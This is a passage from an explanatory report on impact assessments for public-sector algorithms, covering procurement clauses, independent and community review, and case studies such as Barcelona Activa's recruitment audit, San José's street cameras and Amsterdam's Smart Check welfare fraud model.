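| Audit | One audit a year, and another after a substantial modification, with staff interviews, site visits and a right to publish the conclusions | European Commission |
| New versions | Notice of new features, standards to meet before release, and a return to the old version if the new one fails | OMB |

US federal agencies must include the terms on evaluation and test methods where they apply, but OMB only encourages them to include the terms on new versions. The European Commission's clauses bind only those who adopt them. A European agency should keep the optional clause in which the supplier promises to help with its FRIA, since under Article 27 it is expected to take the supplier's information into account.

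The agency still has work to do after copying the clauses. The annex on accuracy is blank, and the buyer fills in the level it requires. The agency might write that the software must not wrongly flag more than 5% of correct claims in any group of at least 500 people. The supplier's risk file will also be incomplete, because the clauses limit it to risks that design or technical information can reduce. For example, the supplier need not mention a six-week suspension, because that is the agency's own policy.

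The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary gives buyers little help in using the clauses. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the shorter version for AI systems that are not high-risk lacks the detailed audit terms of the high-risk version. An agency whose supplier wrongly classed the software as low-risk could therefore get a weaker contract as well as no FRIA. Even under the full version, the agency pays the auditor, and it also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach, so a small council may never be able to afford an audit.

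Suppliers of AI services often replace the underlying model during a contract, so earlier test results no longer describe the product in use. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, has a new contract clause that addresses this. The GSA issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests by the buyer, as the blogger Law Zava explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers but warns that they will lack the GSA's bargaining power. The welfare agency would need access to the new model, as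 well as notice, to rerun its 10,000 claims before the switch.

The June draft of the clause covered only large language models that process government data, so it would not have covered an ordinary scoring model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary of that draft, adds that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Buyers can measure errors by group without these, but not having them matters more when buyers must explain a particular decision. The European Commission offers an optional clause for that purpose, which extends to the source code.

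### Testing the whole process

Even a thorough test of the software would cover only one step in what happens to a claimant. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) shows how much the other steps can matter. Galdón-Clavell audited recruitment at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. Her data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

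She divided the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms. The analyst then searches the platform, which returns a set of profiles. Finally, the analyst picks a shortlist and the employer decides.

The process as a whole seemed to treat men and women alike. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlists looked different when the vacancies were separated by pay and hours.

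| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, though EU law has no such number. By that measure, women were at a disadvantage for full-time and middle-salary jobs, which an overall average would have hidden. In 15 of 20 sectors, the analysts also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than the vacancies they matched men to. The records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. That could be a fault in the records, but if so,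 the agency cannot use them to check for age discrimination. An audit of the tool alone, such as the one New York City requires for hiring software, could miss all of these problems.

Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the gaps came from the platform, the analysts, differences between applicants, or some mixture. Neither she nor the agency could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people, or whether the company had tested it for fairness. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of the filters and search terms they used, or of why they left someone out. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records did not include gender.

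The apparent equality in hiring is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what employers do with its shortlists. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, supplied the method and carries out audits of this kind, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the analysis.

The date of an audit can change its result. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both men's and women's rates would have left a gap of a little over three points, so something else must also have changed. It is unclear from the study whether the process became fairer. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits, which Vought also requires for high-impact AI.

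The welfare agency could find that its own process widens the gap in the software's errors. Suppose investigators clear 80% of the wrongly flagged people in group A but only 60% of those in group B, who have more trouble with official letters. About 122 honest people in group A (1.6%) and 137 in group B (7.2%) would then lose their payments. The software wrongly flags honest people in group B at just over twice the rate for group A, but they would lose their payments at more than four times the rate.

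The agency has to keep records that Barcelona Activa did not have to find out where such a gap arises. For each claim, it should record the score, the software version, what the investigator looked at, the decision and the reason for it, and the date any suspended payment resumed. It should start on the first day of use, because investigators will not remember six months later why they suspended a payment.

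## Who should take part

No one person knows enough to assess the welfare agency's fraud software. The supplier's engineers could rerun the 10,000 past claims, but they would not know why people in group B have so much trouble with the agency's letters. An investigator might guess that the wording is too hard to follow. A claimant could add that people on her estate leave official envelopes unopened because most such mail comes from debt collectors.

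| Who | What they know best | What they tend to miss | Their part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who owns the decision | The budget, and what the agency would do without the software | How staff use it on a busy day | Signs |
| Engineers | How the score responds to the data, and what a change would cost | What happens after the score | Supply tests and descriptions |
| Front-line staff | Which steps they skip when files pile up | People who give up and never call | Describe the process, correct the draft |
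| Lawyers | Whether the agency may suspend payments, and how claimants can appeal | Harms that are legal | Check |
| Privacy and equality specialists | Misuse of records, indirect discrimination | Harms outside their own field | Check |
| Domain experts, such as debt advisers | How honest claims come to look irregular | How this software works | Challenge |
| Independent reviewers | Gaps between what the assessment claims and its evidence | Local habits | Challenge |
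| Affected people | What a suspension does to a household | How common their experience is | Challenge, propose changes |

An employee of the deployer should write the assessment, because the deployer sets the rule for suspending the system and must act on the findings. The writer should not be the manager whose reputation depends on the launch. The agency would learn less from a consultant's assessment, even if it were more polished. In *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) relates the choice of assessor to the assessment's purpose. Developers learn from assessing their own system, while an independent assessor holds them accountable. An agency that wants both learning and accountability needs an employee to write the assessment and someone from outside to challenge it.

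The official who can refuse to buy the software should sign the assessment, and by signing accept the residual risk by name. The reviewer should not sign, because they would then share the blame for a bad launch and might be slow to criticise the software a year later. Claimants should not sign either, because ten people cannot accept a risk on behalf of 100,000, and the agency could later use their signatures as a defence. Claimants could still make some of the design decisions themselves, which the Ada Lovelace Institute considers ideal. Here, that might mean letting them decide what notice people get before a suspension.

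### Independent review

A reviewer may have independence, access to the system or freedom to publish without having the other two. A professor with no ties to the agency who sees only the completed form can judge whether it is coherent, but not whether it is true. An employee from another department can open the case files and discover that investigators suspend people without reading their files, but she may be able to report this only to the manager who ordered the software.

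| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the agency (US federal rule) | Took no direct part in developing the system, but has the same employer | Usually easy | The federal memorandum does not require it |
| Peer reviewer (Canada) | Stands outside the project, but the department chooses and may pay | Documents, and the model where possible | A report or summary before launch |
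| Expert hired by the deployer | May want the next contract | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the contract allows it |
| Public authority | Has its own staff and budget, but may face political pressure | Good if the law lets it demand documents | Depends on the law |

Under the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat first published in January 2025, departments can choose reviewers from other government bodies, universities, civil society or private firms. A reviewer should have at least five years of relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts instead. The guide strongly recommends using several people at every level, so that the review covers both technical and ethical questions.

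The reviewers first check the department's questionnaire answers against the evidence. If they find a discrepancy that would change the assessment, they pause the review until the department has dealt with it. This is a useful safeguard when departments score themselves. The reviewers then examine areas such as data, fairness, privacy, security and the model, but do not always reproduce the department's results. Their report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. The department writes a response, and the responsible Assistant Deputy Minister considers both documents before the system goes live.

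The guide suggests allowing one to three months for all this, early enough to fix problems but late enough for reviewers to examine the system people will use. These aims conflict because by the time the system is finished, the department has usually signed the contract, and it is easier for reviewers to get a letter rewritten than to get the purchase cancelled. An agency could avoid some of this by giving a reviewer the plan before buying the system and the finished system before launching it.

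The guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest, but says any payment should be fair, documented and, where possible, made to the reviewer's institution. That is a sensible compromise, since few people can spend weeks on a review unpaid. The choice of reviewer may matter more, because a department can pass over an expert known for harsh reports without breaking any rule about payment. It can avoid suspicion of doing so by sending the review to an advisory board specified by the Secretariat, which the guide includes as an option. The guide also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, because each would have a reason to be lenient.

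Publication has its own weak points. A department that cites security, privacy or intellectual property can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report, and it writes the summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. The Government of Canada encourages departments to publish their responses but does not require it, so the public could read about a major issue without learning whether anyone fixed it. At Levels II and III, several reviewers produce one consolidated report, which can hide disagreement between them. Level IV requires at least two independent reports, and any department could ask for separate reports at a lower level at little extra cost.

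A public authority, unlike the other reviewers, can have the power to refuse approval. But it may receive an assessment without reviewing it. Article 27, for example, does not make deployers wait for the national authority's approval. The welfare agency would do best to combine two forms of review. A colleague from outside the project could follow the work from the start, with full access to the files. An outside expert, chosen by someone other than the project manager, could then examine the system before launch under a contract that lets her publish her findings. Companies that let outside evaluators examine their AI models have to settle the same terms.

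### Ways of involving affected people

| Method | Useful stage | Cost and payment | Power of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Before the agency writes its requirements, and again after launch | At £20 to £30 an hour, fifteen one-hour interviews cost £300 to £450 in payments | They supply information, and the agency interprets it |
| Workshops with community organisations | From the first idea to the pilot | Two 90-minute sessions for each organisation, with gift cards, interpreters and childcare | They can question the whole project, but the agency need not follow them |
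| Citizen panel | When there is a definite proposal that can still change | Roughly £19,000 to £28,000 for five systems in one design, before staff and venues | Their views go to whoever decides |
| Standing council | Throughout | Continuing staff support and training, and ideally pay | They can follow up earlier promises, but are usually advisory |
| Community-led assessment | At any time, even if the agency has not asked | The community needs its own funds | They set the questions, but may not get access to the system |

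The workshop figures come from Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), created with the GovAI Coalition after 18 months of pilots. In the first session, participants learn what AI is. In the second, staff present the system for about ten minutes and participants discuss it for an hour. The agency repeats this with each group it wants to hear from. It pays the community organisations an honorarium, on top of the gift cards for participants.

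Data & Society advises starting as early as possible. If the welfare agency held its workshops before asking suppliers for information, it could turn claimants' worries into questions for the suppliers, such as whether the score penalises irregular wages. Workshops during a pilot can still change how staff use the software, though probably not which product the agency buys. Data & Society acknowledges that the process does not measure effects. Claimants can explain that a suspension would leave them without rent money, but the agency still needs its own figures on how many people would be left in that position.

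A standing council can draw on what it learned from earlier assessments. San Diego has a Privacy Advisory Board, and the city's guide to its surveillance ordinance (City of San Diego, 2026) covers impact reports, use policies and annual reports. A board can compare the annual report with the predictions in the impact report. Amsterdam also consulted a standing council about its benefits pilot. Council members may come to think like the agency and lose touch with the people they represent, so it helps to rotate some of the seats.

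Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* says the toolkit's materials are also suitable for community organisations that want to assess a system themselves. A tenants' group could do this if the agency refused to consult anyone. It could ask whether the city needs fraud software at all, which might never come up in an agency's workshop. But it would probably lack access to the code, the contract and the error rates.

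If a welfare agency pays claimants to attend, the payment might count as income and reduce their benefit, so the agency should check this before it offers anything. Claimants may also be afraid to describe irregular earnings to the body that investigates fraud. A community organisation can host the sessions and keep the participants' names, and the agency can promise in writing that investigators will never see the notes.

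### San José's street cameras

In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether object detection could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes how the city then mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish. They also trained it to recognise tents and vehicles that people were living in.

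The city wanted the cameras for practical reasons. According to Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, it has 1,500 miles of roads and spent hundreds of staff hours a month looking for hazards. It otherwise relied on residents to report them. The pilot launched in December 2023, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

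The city's digital privacy office expected objections and was already working with Data & Society on a community assessment meant to inform the pilot before any wider use. Many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and the city separately contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Participants wanted to know whether the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles or to help them find housing. They also raised high rents and long waiting lists for shelter, which better software would not change.

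In 2024, while this work was under way, *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. Its reporter, Todd Feathers, called the pilot the first automated surveillance of homelessness in the country, and an advocacy group in Oakland called it dystopian. City staff told another news outlet that they would reassess the project. The city then dropped encampments and lived-in vehicles from its goals and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

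Young and Kneese conclude that the article did more than the assessment to make the city respond, even though both raised many of the same concerns. Their judgement is fairly credible because they belong to the group that ran the assessment and had good reason to credit it instead. But the assessment seems to have contributed an acceptable alternative use for the cameras, which the article did not. We cannot know from one case what the city would have done if it had received the residents' findings privately, without press coverage.

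Young and Kneese draw four lessons from the case. Assessors should report directly to senior decision-makers. They should also do more of their work in public, while keeping private sessions for the people most at risk. City staff said that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. The third lesson is that assessors should build alliances with journalists and advocacy groups, although they may lose the trust of the organisation that gives them access. The fourth is that a slower timetable is valuable in itself, because contact with residents changes how city staff see a project.

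San José held community meetings in February 2025 and released a status report that April, according to the city's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot*. The US Department of Transportation gives the accuracy of pothole detection as 97%, but that figure does not resolve the residents' worries. The city still wants to detect abandoned vehicles, and a car that someone sleeps in can look abandoned on camera. Residents could reasonably ask what happens after a detection, and who checks whether anyone is inside before the car is towed.

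### Access to NHS scans

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 design gave the public a more formal role. The NHS AI Lab, a unit of England's health service, was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large database of chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans. The institute proposed that companies and researchers applying to train or test AI on the scans should have to complete an impact assessment before getting access, which would let the NHS enforce the assessment without a new law.

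The process has seven steps. The applicant's team first spends three to five hours considering the best and worst outcomes of its project and whom it could harm. A data access committee then rejects incomplete or plainly unacceptable applications. The remaining teams attend a workshop with patients and members of the public, revise their assessments, and return to the committee for a decision. The NHS publishes the completed assessments, and the teams revise them after significant changes and at least every two years.

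For the workshops, the Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, chosen to reflect the range of people the systems might affect. Eight to twelve of them would attend each three-hour session. The developers explain their system in plain English and answer questions, then mostly listen while the panel looks for harms, groups them and votes on which matter most. Two "critical friends", one with expertise in data and AI and the other in biomedical science, help the panel understand the system. A rapporteur writes an account of the discussion, and the panel checks it. Over the next two to four weeks, the panel also comments on the developers' plans for reducing the harms and can advise the committee on whether the project should go ahead.

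The rapporteur's account is the best feature of the design. In an earlier version, applicants ran their own workshops. Interviews showed that small teams lacked the means to do this, and the institute worried that applicants would play down what the panel had told them. In the final version, the committee receives both the applicant's revised assessment and the rapporteur's account. If the two differ significantly, the committee can send the applicant back or refuse access, so a developer who left out the panel's main objection would take a considerable risk.

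The committee has at least 11 members and usually decides by majority vote. Two members represent patients, and two come from the Lab. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that this could leave the patients with little influence. It also pointed out that the committee sat inside the NHS, had no basis in statute, could lose its funding and might not know enough about the wider effects of AI. The committee could only control access to data, so a company with its own scans could ignore the process.

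The institute estimated that paying participants £20 to £30 an hour would cost £13,800 to £20,700 for a batch of five applications. Recruitment would add £3,000 and administration £2,000 to £4,000. The payment estimate appears high because it covers all 30 people attending all five workshops, although only eight to twelve are meant to attend each one. If ten people attended each workshop and reviewed only that project's plans, the payments would fall to between £5,400 and £8,100. Staff, facilitators, venues and catering would cost extra.

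There is little to report about how the assessment worked. The NHS AI Lab (2022) announced that a trial would begin in spring 2022 as part of the process for accessing national imaging data. In February 2026, NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* still described the assessment as "being trialled", although the same page marked the programme as completed, and it gave no results. Parts of the design are still worth copying, particularly the separate account for the committee, but the assessment is not proof that a citizen panel improves medical AI.

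### Do mixed teams find more?

There is little direct evidence that people with different knowledge will find more harms, although this seems obvious. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports on three pilots: San José, a South African service for survivors of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco. In all three, participants raised risks that technical audits alone would miss, such as the criminalisation of homelessness, the retraumatisation of survivors and dependence on a chatbot. They did not need AI expertise to do so.

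This is good evidence that such people can find serious risks, but it does not show that they find more than a team of engineers would, because no such team assessed the same systems. An audit of error rates would not have revealed that survivors might relive their trauma, but a thoughtful engineer might have thought of it. In San José, a newspaper article raised many of the same concerns as the residents. The visa study by Das and colleagues comes closer to a comparison, but it compared a form with online posts rather than two kinds of team.

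Evidence from the health service is also indirect. Digital Health's *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) reports that evaluators recommended involving front-line staff and the public, and warned that hospitals and care providers might not adopt systems that do not fit their needs. The evaluators used documents, interviews, site observations and impact analysis, according to the Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*. These methods can reveal why a project struggled, but they are less suited to showing whether involving other people would have prevented the problems.

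A proper test would not be very expensive. Researchers could give several teams of six the same description of the benefits software and the same number of hours to list possible harms. Some teams would have only engineers, some would add lawyers and investigators, and some would include claimants. People who did not know which team wrote each list could then remove duplicates and rate how serious each harm was. After the software had been in use for a year, the researchers could check the lists against complaints and appeals. Equal team sizes matter because 12 people will probably list more harms than six, whatever their jobs. The later check matters too, because time spent on harms that never happen is wasted.

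The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* argues that AIAs need extensive trialling. Until such trials exist, the better argument for a mixed team is that some facts are available only from particular people. The agency can tell without a trial that its engineers cannot describe how investigators behave late on a Friday.

### Objections to consulting the public

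Critics fear that consultation will be for show, with an agency holding workshops and then launching software it had already bought. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that token exercises do nothing to shift power and may harm the people who take part. It recommends paying participants, letting them criticise freely and making developers respond before a committee that can refuse them, but concedes that none of this guarantees a change in the design. An agency can at least tell people at the start which decisions are still open, and publish each point they raise with its answer. If the contract is already signed and only the wording of its letters can change, the agency should say so and let people decide whether to come.

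A second complaint, that a dozen volunteers cannot represent 100,000 claimants, is true, and would be serious if the agency were using them to measure opinion. Their main task, though, is to find harms that nobody has thought of, which one person can do if the group includes the right person. If 10% of claimants have a particular problem, a random group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% have it, the chance falls to 18%, and even a random group of 30 would include one less than half the time. The agency should therefore seek out people at particular risk, such as tenants in arrears. It should also be careful with organisations that speak for others, because a housing charity may know hundreds of cases but have its own views about what its clients ought to want.

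Delay is the objection that project managers feel most. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research*, a commentary based on a workshop of specialists, reports that people often say the difficulties in getting health AI projects approved in the UK centre on these assessments. Those difficulties have more to do with approval paperwork than with talking to patients, but participation can slow a project too. Under the Ada Lovelace design, the workshops run quarterly, so a team that just missed one could wait three months for the next.

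Young and Kneese's reply, that slowness is valuable in itself, goes too far. If the benefits software did speed up payments for 80,000 people, each month of delay would mean another month of slower payments. Extra time is worth having only if someone uses it to learn or change something. The agency can also avoid much of the wait by holding its workshops while the supplier prepares the test data, and by booking the peer reviewer in advance. But it should not save three weeks by consulting claimants after the launch, when the people with most to tell it may already have lost their payments.

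## Deciding whether to go ahead, and reviewing the decision later

Once the welfare agency has its test results, its reviewers' comments and its notes from claimants, an official has to decide whether to go ahead, and has more options than yes and no.

| Decision | When it makes sense | For the benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The remaining harms are small, and the evidence comes from the agency's own cases | Hard to justify when most of the people it flags are honest |
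| Use with conditions | Specific measures would make the harms acceptable, and someone can check them | Investigators must speak to claimants before suspending a payment |
| Limited trial | Only live use can settle an open question | One district uses the software for six months |
| Redesign | The aim is sound, but the design causes the harm | A high score leads to a phone call instead of a suspension |
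| Refusal | The harm outweighs the benefit, the law does not allow it, or something simpler would do | The agency keeps its manual checks and hires two more investigators |

A redesign can also change a system's purpose, as when San José dropped homeless encampments from its camera project. When colleagues disagree, a trial is worth running as a compromise only if the results could change someone's mind. If the official would refuse to profile claimants at any error rate, a trial would put people at risk without changing the official's mind.

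### The decision record

A good decision record lets someone who was not at the meeting understand why the agency made its choice. It lists the options, including making no change, and describes the residual risk in plain words. It includes each objection from reviewers with the agency's answer, and each condition with a deadline and the person responsible. A named official signs it.

The answers to objections deserve the closest reading. Suppose a reviewer objects that the test file contained hardly any tenants in arrears. The agency could answer by collecting more cases, not using the software for such tenants, or explaining why it accepts the gap, but writing "noted" would not be an answer. Vought requires US agencies to include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the official who accepts the risk, so that official cannot later claim not to have known about them.

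Vought wants that official to be at the "lowest appropriate level", and preferably someone responsible for the programme's results. This makes decisions faster and leaves them to people who know the work, but a manager with savings targets has a reason to find the risk acceptable. Amsterdam chose to move such decisions upwards. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's audit office, the mayor and aldermen promised that high-risk algorithms would need their approval. That seems right for fraud software, because it is a political question how much unequal treatment a city will tolerate.

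### Setting limits before a trial

The agency should decide which results would end a trial before it scores the first live claim. Six months later it will have paid the supplier and trained its staff, and people who have spent two years on a project can explain away almost any bad result. Limits also protect the project from opponents who seize on one bad week. For the benefits software, the agency might set these:

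- It stops if the rates at which the software wrongly flags honest people in groups A and B differ by more than three percentage points, once it has scored at least 1,000 honest claimants in each group.
- It stops if fewer than 40% of flagged claims turn out to be wrongful, which is the rate for its manual checks, once it has investigated 300 of them.
- It pauses at once, whatever the sample, if an honest claimant goes more than ten days without money.

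The minimum sample matters because a small sample can show a gap by chance or miss a real one. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of honest people in each group, a trial with 200 people per group would still show a gap of more than three points about one time in seven. With 1,000 per group, that would happen in fewer than one trial in 500. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, the agency would notice the gap about 95% of the time with 1,000 people per group, but only 75% of the time with 200.

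Honest members of group B make about 19% of claims, so the agency would need to score roughly 5,300 claims to include 1,000 from this group. If the district is too small for that, the agency must either run a longer trial or admit that the trial cannot settle the question.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a welfare fraud model called Smart Check (Slimme Check) in 2019. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model would replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications, choosing which ones to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer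 people and find more errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer residents would face debt collection.

The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose workings staff can follow, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, lists a DPIA, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. It also describes training against automation bias, and checks by several employees after an application is flagged and before a decision is made. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

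The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city in March 2022, after three meetings, to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, the Participation Council also objected to the lack of democratic control and to variables such as year of birth. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Members of the elected city council heard of it only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to begin.

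The city first tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Dutch applicants fared worse on another reasonable measure, since 39.6% of those the model flagged had done nothing to warrant investigation, against 33.3% of the others it flagged. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

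The city then reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

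| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often, and non-Western ones almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Nearly equal | A gap remained |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

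During the pilot in mid-2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the people it flagged. It sent more people to investigators than before, but the investigators were barely more likely to find a problem. Part of the explanation is probably that the model's cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

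Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its code and the totals that city staff calculated for it from the real data, although the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

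The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced their screening entirely. If so, the pilot could not show whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers, and the hope that it would be was one of the main reasons for building it.

In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, and he said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

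No trial can provide certainty. The audit office had urged Amsterdam's executive to discuss with the council how sure it needed to be that an algorithm was free of bias. The executive agreed in October 2023, after the trial, and planned the discussion for 2024. Amsterdam therefore ran and ended the trial before deciding what result would be good enough.

People who think the safeguards worked can point out that the city looked for bias, found it, and stopped the project within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the stopped project, regrets the decision because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

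Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it should never have scored real people. He argued that correcting for nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for migrant women could leave out some smaller group. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

The safeguards limited the damage but did little to test whether the project should exist. The Participation Council had objected to certain variables, which the city could address by deleting them. It had also objected that 3% fraud did not justify profiling every applicant. Someone with the power to reject the project should have given a reasoned answer to that second objection before the data scientists began correcting the model.

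### Waivers and pilots under the US rules

Vought lets an agency's chief AI officer waive one or more of the minimum practices for high-impact AI for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, and must reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly. It must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

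Pilots are easier to exempt from the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record. Where possible, people can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable. Vought sets no maximum size or length for pilots, and agencies must publish a summary of waivers but not of pilots.

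A trial like Amsterdam's could probably qualify, since it lasted a few months and covered 1,600 applications. But people can lose their income in a pilot just as they can after a full launch, so an agency should be slow to call bias tests or appeals impracticable, and should set an end date that it cannot extend without a new decision. It should also take care with how it offers an opt-out, because an applicant who has to pay rent next week may fear that refusing will look suspicious.

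### Review after launch

Smart Check passed its main fairness test and then failed in use, so an agency cannot rely for long on pre-launch results. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts goes further, arguing that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. Vought requires continued testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to catch changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it. Each month, the welfare agency could compare its forecasts with wrongful flags by group, the share of flagged people whom investigators clear, and the length of suspensions.

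The organisation using the software should reassess it on a fixed date, and sooner if a result crosses a set limit, the supplier changes the model, or several complaints describe the same problem. Complaints can reveal problems that no accuracy test would, such as ten claimants all receiving their letters after the deadline to reply.

Vought also requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Appeals can help identify individual mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. If 40 of the 122 honest people who lose their payments in group A appealed, but only 10 of the 137 in group B did, an official who counted appeals would conclude that group A had the bigger problem. The agency should therefore also recheck random samples of uncontested suspensions and of claims that the software never flagged. A right of appeal won't do much to reassure claimants,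 either. A study of benefit recipients, described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

### Withdrawing a system safely

US agencies must have a plan for taking high-impact AI out of use when it performs badly, and must stop using it altogether if they cannot properly reduce the risk. Vought does not set out the steps. For the benefits software, they might be:

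1. Stop scoring new claims and return to manual checks. This is possible only if the agency has kept enough trained staff, so it should not cut those jobs during a trial.
2. Review every current suspension, and resume payment unless an investigator has evidence apart from the score.
3. Look back at closed cases, write to people who may have lost money wrongly, and pay what the agency owes them.
4. Save the logs, the scores and a record of the software version before the supplier's contract ends, because claimants may need them for an appeal.
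5. Correct the public record. Amsterdam's register entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but a version last changed in September 2025 still claimed that the model treats groups more equally and picks cases better than staff.

The agency should also check the manual process it is returning to, since withdrawal brings back whatever faults that had.

### Signs that the decision came first

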